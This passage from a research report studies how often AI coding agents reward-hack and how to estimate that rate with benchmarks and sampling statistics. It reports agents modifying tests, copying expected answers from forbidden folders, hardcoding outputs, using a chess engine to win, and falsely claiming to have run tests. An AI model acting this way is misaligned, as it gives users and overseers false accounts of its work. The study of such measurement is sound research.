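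But many hacks happen too early for this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the solution and the tests for 89 realistic computer tasks in a folder, with a note that agents should not explore it. In half of the runs that included a hack, the first hack came within the first quarter of the run. Some of these agents probably didn't yet know whether they could solve the task. Unsolvable tasks also don't always lead to more hacking. In the BaitBench tests by Prasad and colleagues, agents hacked least on the tasks with no signal to find, although the labelling rule explains part of that.

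### Tasks in which every pass is a hack

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass. They had a language model change the tests in two existing benchmarks, SWE-bench (bugs in real software) and LiveCodeBench (contest problems), so that the tests contradict the written specification. In the *one-off* version, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the *conflicting* version, an added test contradicts an existing one. The instructions told agents to stop and point out any faulty tests, and not to modify them. Any pass therefore counts as a hack, without a judge having to assess it.

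Hacking rates varied widely even though every task was unsolvable. GPT-5 hacked 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Its rate also depended on the instructions. On the conflicting contest problems, it fell from 92% with loose instructions to 1% with the strictest. Letting the agent end a task by flagging it for a human lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. To estimate a rate for real use, researchers therefore need to give their unsolvable test tasks the same instructions and options for ending the task that real requests have.

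Most of these tasks are wrongly checked rather than impossible by the definitions above, because an agent can still fix the bug or write the function that the specification describes. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) point out in *EvilGenie* that many of the hacks in ImpossibleBench correct a wrong test. This breaks the instructions, but some users would welcome it. The results are therefore more relevant to real requests with faulty tests than to requests that nobody could fulfil.

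Even tasks built to be unsolvable need checking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excludes 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files were broken. Some did not compile, for example. Zhong and colleagues had checked that each altered test failed both with and without the original bug fix. A file that doesn't compile fails in both cases, so their check could not detect this fault.

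### Ambiguous problems

Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard contest problems, most of them solvable, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. In nine problems, which they call ambiguous, the tests reject some correct answers or contradict the problem statement. For at least one of these, the expected output is arbitrary, so an agent can hardly pass without copying the answers or changing the tests.

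| Agent | Hacks on 145 unambiguous problems | Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44.4%) |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33.3%) |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 1 (0.7%) | 2 (22.2%) |
| All three | 5 of 435 runs (1.1%) | 9 of 27 runs (33.3%) |

The ambiguous problems made up 6% of the set but accounted for 9 of the 14 hacks. These counts exclude *heuristic solutions*, which work for many inputs without solving the problem in general. Claude Code submitted heuristic solutions for 20.7% of the unambiguous problems, so counting them as hacks would greatly narrow the gap between its hack rates on ambiguous and unambiguous problems.

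The grouping may also have exaggerated the difference. GPT-5 identified seven of the ambiguous problems, and the researchers added two more while reviewing runs, most of which a detector had flagged. A problem might therefore have entered the ambiguous group partly because an agent hacked it. Even if all three agents hacked both of the added problems, moving those two back would still leave a hacking rate of 14% (3 of 21 runs) on the ambiguous problems and 2.5% (11 of 441) on the rest.

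Ambiguous tasks seem to need their own group. GPT-5 hacked 44% of them, but almost none of the impossible contest problems in ImpossibleBench when it had similar tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hardcode a correct alternative answer than a wrong one.

A chess experiment separates ambiguity from difficulty more clearly. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told GPT-6 Astra that a game would measure its ability to beat the best chess programs, and left a chess engine accessible. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning. Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. Winning honestly was just as hard under both prompts, so the unclear wording probably accounted for much of the engine use.

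### Hard tasks with a known solution

SpecBench contains 30 programming tasks, from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each comes with a reference solution that passes every test, so all of them can be solved, but many are too hard for current agents. The visible tests cover features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

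The gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grows with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The fit is loose (R² = 0.21), so size predicts the gap only roughly. Weaker models have larger gaps because they pass nearly as many visible tests as stronger models but fewer hidden ones.

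Most of the gap seems to reflect inability. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the stored compiler outputs were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers don't consider this deliberate hacking, though a definition of reward hacking based only on outcomes, rather than on behaviour, would include it.

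In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set even longer tasks, which they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. All 20 tasks have a human-written solution, but every agent solved fewer than 30% of them. Agents attempted a hack in 13.8% of 1,300 audited runs and submitted work containing one in 10.2%. None of these submissions earned credit. Both rates are lower bounds because the audit could detect only hacks that left traces.

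On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted a hack in 26.0% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, but Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5% and MiniMax M2.7 in none. Being unable to solve a task honestly gives a model an incentive to hack, but it doesn't determine whether the model will.

Before accepting a task, Desai and colleagues typically had frontier agents attempt it three times, and reviewers read the logs to judge whether failures came from the agents' lack of ability or from a faulty task. Asking the agents whether the task was feasible would not have been enough, because some runs failed when an agent wrongly declared the task infeasible.

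### Where the results disagree

The studies conflict on whether models hack more when tasks are harder. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, gave five models puzzles at five levels of difficulty. They made the word game Wordle harder, for example, by allowing fewer guesses, but kept the available shortcuts the same. Hacking increased with difficulty for most models and games, as it did in Thaman's harder task variants. In ImpossibleBench, however, models hacked more often when the original version of the task was easy.

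These findings are compatible. No ImpossibleBench task can be solved honestly, however difficult the original task was, so a harder original doesn't make a shortcut more valuable. It may make the shortcut harder to carry out because, as Zhong and colleagues suggest, an agent still needs time to understand the code. In the puzzles, the chance of honest success does vary, so they are better evidence about the effect of solvability.

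The studies' results also differ on whether more capable models hack more. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but generally hacked more in ImpossibleBench, though newer Claude models were an exception. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a study by the coding company Cursor, which found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successful runs on one benchmark retrieved an existing fix instead of working it out. Greater capability may give a model fewer reasons to hack but more ways to do it, since SpecBench's gap shrinks when a model can do more of the work and Cursor's count grows when a model is better at finding answers.

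Researchers can't take a hacking rate for unsolvable tasks directly from one of these benchmarks, because the rates differ widely between them. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four recent models on two of the benchmarks, and the models hacked 78–100% of the ImpossibleBench tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 hacked least often of the four on ImpossibleBench but most often when the solution was in a forbidden folder.

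### How the unsolvable share changes the overall rate

Suppose 10% of the tasks people give a model are ones it can't solve honestly, and it hacks on 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. Weighting each group by its share of use gives the first row below.

| Situation | Unsolvable share | Hacking rate on unsolvable tasks | Hacking rate on other tasks | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 10% | 20% | 0.5% | 2.45% |
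| Current model, share misjudged | 5% | 20% | 0.5% | 1.48% |
| Better model, same requests | 5% | 30% | 0.5% | 1.98% |
| Better model, harder requests | 10% | 30% | 0.5% | 3.45% |

Unsolvable tasks account for about 82% of the current model's hacks. Researchers who estimated that 5% of tasks are unsolvable would therefore underestimate the overall hack rate by 40%, even if they perfectly measured the rates for solvable and unsolvable tasks.

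The better model can solve half of the tasks that its predecessor could not. It hacks more often on the rest, but the overall rate falls to 1.98% because fewer tasks are unsolvable. A company that published only the overall rate would report an improvement. If users then bring harder work and the unsolvable share returns to 10%, the rate rises to 3.45%, well above the predecessor's. The improvement disappears once the unsolvable share reaches 6.6%.

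Users do seem to request harder work as models improve. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of Codex users who request work that would take a person a full day rose sharply over five months. Whether the share of requests that can't be solved honestly also rises depends on whether requests become harder faster than models improve, and their data don't show whether that is happening.

### Estimating solvability from logs

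Researchers can estimate the overall rate of reward hacking from a random sample of real tasks without sorting them, but they need to know which tasks can be solved honestly to explain that rate, predict how it will change, or apply rates from test suites to real use. Logs rarely contain an answer key, so every way of estimating solvability has some bias.

Researchers can replay a request several times and check whether any honest attempt succeeds. With too few attempts, they will classify some solvable tasks as unsolvable. A model that succeeds in 10% of honest attempts has a 59% chance of failing five times in a row and a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Researchers can also classify an unsolvable task as solvable if they mistake an undetected hack for an honest success.

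Excluding hacked runs can still overstate a model's honest ability. Roth and colleagues measure honest ability in their games by the *hack-free win rate*, the share of games won among those without a hack. Suppose a model playing honestly would win 50 of 100 games, but it hacks in 40 of the 50 it would have lost. It wins 50 of the remaining 60, so its hack-free win rate is 83%, far above its honest win rate of 50%.

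One way to check whether a task can be solved honestly is to give it to a stronger model. If that model solves it honestly, the task is possible, but it may still be too hard for the model under test. Counting it as solvable would then understate the share of tasks that the tested model can't solve honestly. A failure is weaker evidence, since an expert might still succeed. The stronger model may also have looked up the answer, as Opus 4.8 Max often did in Cursor's study. This check isn't available for the most capable model, since there is no stronger one.

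Experts can review a random subsample of tasks to estimate how many are unsolvable. They can recognise missing information and contradictory instructions, and they can distinguish the four reasons for failure. If they judge 40 of 400 tasks unsolvable, the share is 10%, give or take about 3 percentage points. In the example above, this range corresponds to an overall rate between 1.9% and 3.0%. But experts tend to judge what a person could do, which may differ from what the model can do. They can also miss small faults in a task, and they can't attempt tasks that would take weeks. They should judge solvability before they see whether the model hacked, so that this doesn't influence their judgment.

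A user's later complaint that the code still fails is evidence that the attempt failed, but not necessarily that the task was unsolvable, since a careless mistake on an easy task can prompt the same complaint. If the user later posts a working solution, the task could be solved, but perhaps only with information the model didn't have. The most serious bias comes from hacks that fool the user, because a user who believes the work is finished has no reason to complain. Researchers who rely on complaints will therefore miss many of the unsolvable tasks on which the model hacked.

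Labelling errors also make the two groups' hacking rates look closer than they are. If researchers labelled 20% of the unsolvable tasks as solvable and 5% of the solvable tasks as unsolvable, the rates in the original example would appear to be 13% instead of 20% for unsolvable tasks, and 0.95% instead of 0.5% for solvable ones. The overall rate in a random sample would still be 2.45%, because these errors only move tasks from one group to the other.

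### Fixed groups and groups that change with the model

Researchers comparing models over time can either keep the same task groups for every model or regroup the tasks by what each model can solve. This choice can reverse the apparent trend. The table below splits the worked example's tasks into three groups, before users bring any harder ones.

| Tasks | Share of requests | Old model's hacking rate | New model's hacking rate |
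|---|---|---|---|
| Both models can solve | 90% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Only the new model can solve | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Neither model can solve | 5% | 30% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 2.45% | 1.98% |

The new model doesn't hack more often in any row, but its behaviour looks worse if researchers sort the tasks again for each model. The hacking rate on unsolvable tasks then rises from 20% to 30%, because the group no longer includes the tasks on which the old model hacked less. If researchers keep the old model's groups, the rate on the hard tasks falls from 20% to about 15%. This could be mistaken for greater honesty, although the new model is just as likely as the old one to hack on a task that neither can solve.

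Fixed groups are easier for others to reproduce, but they become less informative as models improve. Once models can solve nearly everything in the hard group, its hacking rate is weak evidence of what they do when they are stuck. In EvilGenie, hacking by Anthropic's reasoning models declined over time, but Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that it had only moved to harder tasks.

The post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a small hint of this. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on a separate programming task after the testers raised the target score so that it could not easily reach it. The author calls the results very tentative, and a single task can't show how common such cheating is.

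Tasks that are impossible for anyone are an exception, since no improvement in ability makes them solvable. A fixed set of these can show whether models are becoming more honest about failure, if the instructions stay the same and models don't recognise the tasks as tests. For other tasks, researchers can run the old and new models on the same sample and publish all three rows of the table. They also need a sample of requests made after the release to see whether the unsolvable share has changed.

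## Sampling methods for behaviour that is rare

A random sample of real tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the rate, but when the behaviour is rare, most of the labels go to sessions without hacks. If a model hacks in 0.13% of sessions, researchers who label 4,000 sessions can expect to find about five hacks. By chance they might find three or eight instead, which would make the estimate 0.08% or 0.20%. Survey statisticians have methods for getting more information from the same number of labels. Most of these methods use a quick automatic score to identify sessions that look suspicious before they are labelled.

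### The cost of a plain random sample

A sample with no hacks still puts a limit on the rate. If the true rate is *r*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn sessions contain no hack is

(1 − *r*)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−rn</sup>,

which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. Zero hacks in *n* sessions therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. To show that a rate is below 0.003%, researchers have to label 100,000 sessions and find nothing. A single hack among them raises the bound to about 0.0047%.

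The rule of three works only if researchers know what they are looking for and would recognise a single case. Searching for unknown kinds of misbehaviour takes more data. With 700,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds of misalignment that occurred in more than roughly 0.003% of conversations, whereas the rule would give a bound of 0.0004%. Their bound was higher because they required ten cases of a behaviour instead of one and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

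Measuring a rate takes a larger sample than bounding it. If a plain sample contains *K* hacks, the standard error is about 1/√*K* of the rate, so estimating the rate to within 20% with 95% confidence requires nearly 100 hacks. GPT-5.4 did confirmation hacking in 17.6 of every 100,000 turns, so finding that many cases would take about 550,000 turns. OpenAI can label that many chat replies, but a judge would have far more to read in long coding sessions.

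Plain sampling with *n* samples gives almost no information about how often a behaviour much rarer than one in *n* occurs. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the samples will nearly always contain no cases, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or one in a hundred billion billion.

### Weighting each hack by its chance of selection

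Researchers can find more hacks by giving suspicious sessions a higher chance of entering the sample and then weighting each session by one over its inclusion probability. Let *π*<sub>i</sub> be that probability for session *i*, and let *y*<sub>i</sub> be 1 if the session contains a hack and 0 if it doesn't. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* of the number of hacks in the log is

estimated hacks = Σ *y*<sub>i</sub> / *π*<sub>i</sub>,

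where the sum runs over the sampled sessions. Dividing by the number of sessions in the log gives the rate.

To see why this is unbiased, consider session *i*. It enters the sample with probability *π*<sub>i</sub> and adds *y*<sub>i</sub>/*π*<sub>i</sub> to the sum; otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is *π*<sub>i</sub> × *y*<sub>i</sub>/*π*<sub>i</sub> = *y*<sub>i</sub>, which is what it would add if researchers labelled the whole log. Over all sessions, these averages sum to the true number of hacks.

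An inaccurate score makes the estimate less precise, but the estimate stays correct on average. However, every session that might contain a hack must have some chance of selection. If researchers label only flagged sessions, they will miss every hack that the score misses, and weighting can't correct for this.

### Dividing the labels between flagged and unflagged sessions

How much more often should researchers sample the suspicious sessions? In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between groups, now known as *Neyman allocation*. Each group receives labels in proportion to its size times its spread:

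*n*<sub>h</sub> = *n* × *N*<sub>h</sub>*S*<sub>h</sub> / (*N*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>1</sub> + … + *N*<sub>k</sub>*S*<sub>k</sub>), with *S*<sub>h</sub> = √(*r*<sub>h</sub>(1 − *r*<sub>h</sub>)).

Here *n* is the total number of labels, *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of sessions in group *h*, and *r*<sub>h</sub> is its hacking rate. *S*<sub>h</sub> is the standard deviation of the labels in the group. When nearly every session has the same label, *S*<sub>h</sub> is small and a few labels describe the group well.

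In a hypothetical log of a million sessions, a score that takes little compute flags 1%. The model hacks in 8% of the flagged sessions and 0.05% of the rest, so the log contains 800 flagged hacks and 495 unflagged ones, for a total rate of 0.13%. The standard deviation is about 12 times as large in the flagged group (0.271 against 0.022), but the unflagged group has 99 times as many sessions. Allocating 4,000 labels in proportion to each group's size times its standard deviation therefore puts 437 in the flagged group.

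| How researchers divide 4,000 labels | Flagged | Unflagged | Expected hacks found | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | about 40 | about 3,960 | 5 | 0.057 |
| Neyman allocation | 437 | 3,563 | 37 | 0.039 |
| Half to each group | 2,000 | 2,000 | 161 | 0.050 |
| Nine tenths to the flagged group | 3,600 | 400 | 288 | 0.111 |

Neyman allocation finds seven times as many hacks as a plain sample, but its standard error is only about a third lower. A plain sample would need about 8,400 labels to match the precision of Neyman allocation. Putting nine tenths of the labels in the flagged group finds far more hacks than a plain sample but gives a much worse estimate.

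The unflagged group accounts for 89% of the variance. Under Neyman allocation, researchers can expect to find fewer than two hacks in the sample from this group. Each represents 278 sessions, so finding one more or one fewer changes the overall estimate by 0.028 points. A session that the judge wrongly labels as a hack has the same effect. Even if researchers knew the flagged group's rate exactly, the standard error would fall only from 0.039 to 0.037.

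A score that misses fewer hacks helps much more. If the flagged group is the same as before but the model hacks in only 0.005% of unflagged sessions, the total rate is 0.085%, and the flagged group holds 94% of all hacks instead of 62%. The standard error is then 0.046 percentage points with a plain sample and 0.015 with Neyman allocation, so 4,000 labels under Neyman allocation give the same precision as about 36,000 from a plain sample.

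However, researchers can't confirm from this sample that the score is this good. There is an 87% chance that none of its roughly 2,880 unflagged sessions contains a hack. If none does, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.10% for the rate among unflagged sessions, which is 20 times the true rate. Software that computes the standard error from such a sample will treat the unflagged rate as exactly zero and report an interval that is too narrow. Researchers who find no unflagged hacks should therefore add the rule-of-three bound for that group. Here it would put the upper limit for the total rate at about 0.18% or slightly more, compared with an estimate of about 0.08%.

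The rule is also hard to apply because it requires each group's hacking rate, which is what researchers are trying to estimate. For this reason, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed models. But a rough guess is often enough. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If researchers assumed an unflagged rate of 0.005% when it was really 0.05%, they would give about 1,120 labels to the flagged group instead of 437, and the standard error would be 0.042 instead of 0.039. Results from the previous month, or from a few hundred pilot labels in the flagged group, should usually be close enough.

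### Pinterest's daily measurements

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has used every day for over a year. The system samples content with unequal probabilities to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks the platform's rules. In this estimate, an image with a million views counts a million times as much as an image with one.

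Each image or other item gets a sampling weight based on its number of views *C* and a risk score *s* from Pinterest's safety models:

*w* = *C*<sup>ν</sup> (*s*<sup>γ</sup> + *ε*).

The exponents *ν* and *γ* set how strongly views and risk affect selection, and the small constant *ε* keeps the weight above zero when the risk score is near zero. New items without a score get the day's median score so that they can enter the sample. A program then draws items with probabilities based on these weights, and a language model labels them. The estimate uses a version of Horvitz and Thompson's estimator for draws with replacement, which divides each item's contribution by its selection probability.

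Using the risk score increased the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. These factors don't measure how much more precise the estimates became. In the worked example above, finding seven times as many hacks improved precision only about as much as doubling the number of labels would. Dobi and colleagues found narrower intervals in a simulation, but violating items in it usually had much higher scores than the rest.

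They also track an effective sample size, using the same formula that measures how much unequal weights reduce the information in a test suite. That formula depends only on the weights, not on whether the high-risk items really are worse. For the Neyman allocation above, it gives about 3,600, although the sample is as informative as 8,400 plain labels. The standard error is therefore a better measure of this kind of design.

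When Pinterest's engineers replace the risk model, they compute estimates with both the old and the new scores and check that the two estimates agree within sampling error. A developer could use the same check to improve its hack detector while keeping its monthly rates comparable. Pinterest also stores how many of each sampled item's views came from each country and part of the app, so one sample gives separate rates for each. A sample of coding sessions could likewise give separate rates for each product or programming language, although the rates for small groups would be imprecise.

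*Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest reuses these labels for about 100 experiments a day. Pinterest divides items into ranges of the model score and measures the violation rate in each range once. It can then estimate an experiment's violation rate without new labels by weighting those rates by each range's share of the experiment's views. In about 300 checks, the method's 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time.

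The shortcut assumes that items with the same score are equally likely to be violations everywhere, which is doubtful when an experiment changes what people see. In a test of stricter filtering, direct labelling showed a fall of 0.70 percentage points in one category, while the shortcut gave an estimate of 1.03. The assumption is even riskier for a new AI model. A score calibrated on the old model's hacks may give low values to new kinds of hack, and reusing the old rates would then hide the increase they cause. Developers comparing models should label fresh samples from each one.

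### Stratified importance sampling

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, who work at Amazon, combine strata with unequal probabilities to estimate how often a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) makes mistakes. They divide the cases into strata by information they already have, such as the predicted category, and label cases from each stratum in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, they are more likely to select cases whose score suggests a likely error. This second step is *importance sampling*, in which researchers draw from a distribution *q* that favours the rare event instead of the original distribution *p*, then multiply each result by *p*/*q* to correct for the difference. For cases drawn from a log, this amounts to dividing each result by the case's selection probability.

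The gain is the mean squared error of a plain random sample divided by that of the new method, so a gain of 4 means that a plain sample would need about four times as many labels to be as accurate.

| Data | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Amazon's own data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
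| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 2.46% | 50 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone did slightly worse than a plain sample because the score was a poor guide to the errors. Adding strata made it better than a plain sample. But on another set of handwritten digits, with 80 labels, importance sampling alone had a gain of 3.4 and the combination only 2.2. The combined method can lose precision if the score gives errors within a stratum a low chance of selection.

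The lowest error rate in these tests was 0.44%, or about 1,500 classifier errors in 342,000 cases. Many kinds of reward hacking in chat are 10 to 100 times rarer. The gains could be larger at those rates, because a simple random sample would waste more labels on cases without hacks, but only if very few hacks get low scores.

### Using these methods for reward hacking

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of deployment simulation could estimate rare risks by using stratified sampling and correcting for the resulting bias. No published estimate of reward hacking seems to use this method yet. OpenAI has a related tool called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to identify "high-value data for evaluation". Such data is useful for testing a model, but researchers can't use it to estimate a rate unless they also know each example's chance of selection.

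A score for coding sessions can combine several signals that are easy to compute. A program can check whether the agent edited a test file, opened a folder with expected answers, or claimed in its final message to have run tests that don't appear in the record. A small model could also rate each session from only the user's request and the final message. These signals work best for known kinds of hack. New kinds will mostly end up in the unflagged group, which is another reason to keep labelling sessions from that group.

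In a replay study, researchers can compute the score before or after the replay. If they base it on the new model's work, they have to replay every session first, and unequal sampling reduces only the cost of labelling. If they base it on the logged prefix and what the older model did next, they can choose sessions first and replay only those. For long agent tasks, replay may cost more than labelling. But the earlier score will be less accurate, because it predicts the new model's behaviour from the old one's, and it may be least accurate when the two models behave very differently.

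### Sessions from the same user, project or task

The standard errors so far assume that sessions are independent, so they can be too small if hacks cluster by user or project.

The *design effect* is the factor by which such clustering increases the variance of an estimate. If each cluster contributes *m* sessions to the sample,

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the labels of two sessions in the same cluster. It is 0 if sessions in a cluster are no more alike than other sessions, and 1 if they all have the same label. With 10 sessions from each of 400 users and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 4,000 sessions are then only as informative as about 2,100 independent ones.

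Heavy users can make this much worse. When clusters differ in size, researchers should replace *m* with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of sessions. If one user contributes 400 of the 4,000 sessions and everyone else contributes one, the average is only 1.1 sessions per user, but this formula gives *m* ≈ 41. With the same correlation, the design effect is about 5, and the sample gives about as much information as 800 independent sessions. This problem can be extreme in public datasets.

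If researchers draw sessions at random from a log and want only the rate in that log, the ordinary standard error is correct, however the hacks cluster. They need to correct for clustering if they first choose users or projects and then take several sessions from each, or if the rate should describe other users or a later month. For example, if one customer accounts for a quarter of all hacks and then leaves, the rate may fall sharply even though the model hasn't changed. A simple way to allow for clustering is to recompute the estimate many times, each time drawing whole users or projects at random with replacement, and see how much it varies.

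The same problem affects test suites that run each task many times. Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 runs on 20 very long programming tasks, or 65 per task, and found attempted hacks in 13.8% of the runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be about 1 percentage point. If the rate is used as an estimate for other tasks of this kind, a correlation of 0.1 between runs on the same task would give a design effect of 7.4 and a standard error of about 2.6 points. More runs on the same 20 tasks would barely reduce that error.

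Clustering can still be worth its cost. Rebuilding a codebase for replay takes work, and once it exists, researchers can replay several sessions in it cheaply. If preparing a project costs *c* times as much as replaying and labelling one session, the most economical number of sessions per project is

*m* = √(*c*(1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*).

With *c* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.1, this is about 13. If the correlation is 0.5, it is only four or five.

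A rate per user also calls for sampling in two stages. To estimate what share of Pinterest's users saw any violating content on a given day, Dobi and colleagues suggest sampling users first, then views within each user. An AI company could use the same design to estimate how many of its customers experienced a hack. But if it labels only some of a customer's sessions, it will miss customers whose only hack was in a session it skipped, so the estimate needs a correction.

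### Forecasting events too rare to appear in the sample

Weighting can't help if the sample contains no hacks. To say more than the rule of three allows, researchers need an assumption about how rare events relate to the more common ones they can observe.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For each prompt, they estimate an *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single answer shows the behaviour. This probability can be above zero, for example one in a million, even if every answer they have seen was harmless. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as they test more prompts, and extrapolate to the number of prompts the model will receive in use.

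The trend is a straight line on a suitable scale. If *p* is a prompt's elicitation probability, its score is −log(−log *p*). For many distributions, the scores of the riskiest prompts rise by a constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. A simplified example with invented numbers shows what it implies:

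| Share of prompts that are at least this risky | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

Each step multiplies the exponent by two thirds, taking it from 6 to 4, then to about 2.7 and 1.8. In a test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each, the researchers would almost certainly not see the behaviour. With 100,000 prompts, they should expect at least one prompt to produce it about once in 60 attempts.

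In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that Claude models would give specific dangerous instructions about chemical and biological substances. They fitted a line through the highest scores from 100 to 1,000 prompts and used it to forecast that chance for the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was a factor of about 50. Fitting a standard bell curve to all the scores gave an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

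The share of prompts on which a model shows a behaviour routinely, for example in more than half of its answers, is more relevant to reward hacking. Jones and colleagues forecast such shares from test sets that contained no such prompts, using the probability of a keyword that signals the behaviour. Their forecasts were off by a factor of six or seven on average, compared with more than 2,000 for the bell curve. That error is too large for comparing two models, but a developer could use such a forecast to judge whether to expect a handful of cases or thousands.

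These forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use. This assumption fails when people give new models harder work. The method also assumes that the trend among the ten riskiest prompts continues, which fails if a rare kind of task has its own risk and is missing from the test set. A test on 1,000 ordinary coding tasks might produce a smooth trend without showing what the model does on the one task in 50,000 where it can reach the grading server. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so extending them to billions of prompts relies more heavily on the trend.

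The number of runs required is a further obstacle. The main experiments computed the probability of one particular sentence directly from the model, without generating many answers. A hack can take many forms, so researchers would have to run each task repeatedly and label the results. Running each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would take 100,000 runs, which is practical for short chat replies but expensive for agents that work for hours.

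### The risk from a single prompt

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed for each prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generate answers with an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often. They create the copy by *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals as it writes. For each bad answer, they divide the probability that the original model would write that text by the probability that the altered copy would. They then estimate the original model's risk by adding up these ratios and dividing by the total number of answers.

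Suppose the altered copy misbehaves in 150 of 500 answers, and the original model was 1/3,000 as likely as the copy to write each of the bad ones. The original model's estimated rate of misbehaviour is then 150 × (1/3,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no bad ones.

On requests for harmful help and on prompts that invite flattery or invented facts, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Plain sampling also showed that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model sometimes complies with. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but complied at least once with 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times.

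The altered copy must be able to produce every kind of bad answer that the original can. If it hacks only by editing tests, while the original sometimes copies answers from a hidden folder, the estimate will usually miss the copying and come out too low. The method also needs an accurate judge and access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies by small models that don't reason before answering. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the likelihood ratios across turns. In a long agent run, this product would probably vary so widely that a few runs would determine the estimate.

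Wu and Hilton applied importance sampling to the prompts instead of the answers. They estimated probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 with about 65,000 runs of very small models, and checked the results against more than four billion random samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from the models' internal signals, and both were better than plain sampling. They could calculate the importance weights because their artificial prompts had known probabilities. Nobody knows the probability that a user will write a particular prompt, but researchers can give every prompt in a log the same probability and estimate the rate for that log.

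A precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would comply rose from about one in a million to 19% with the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

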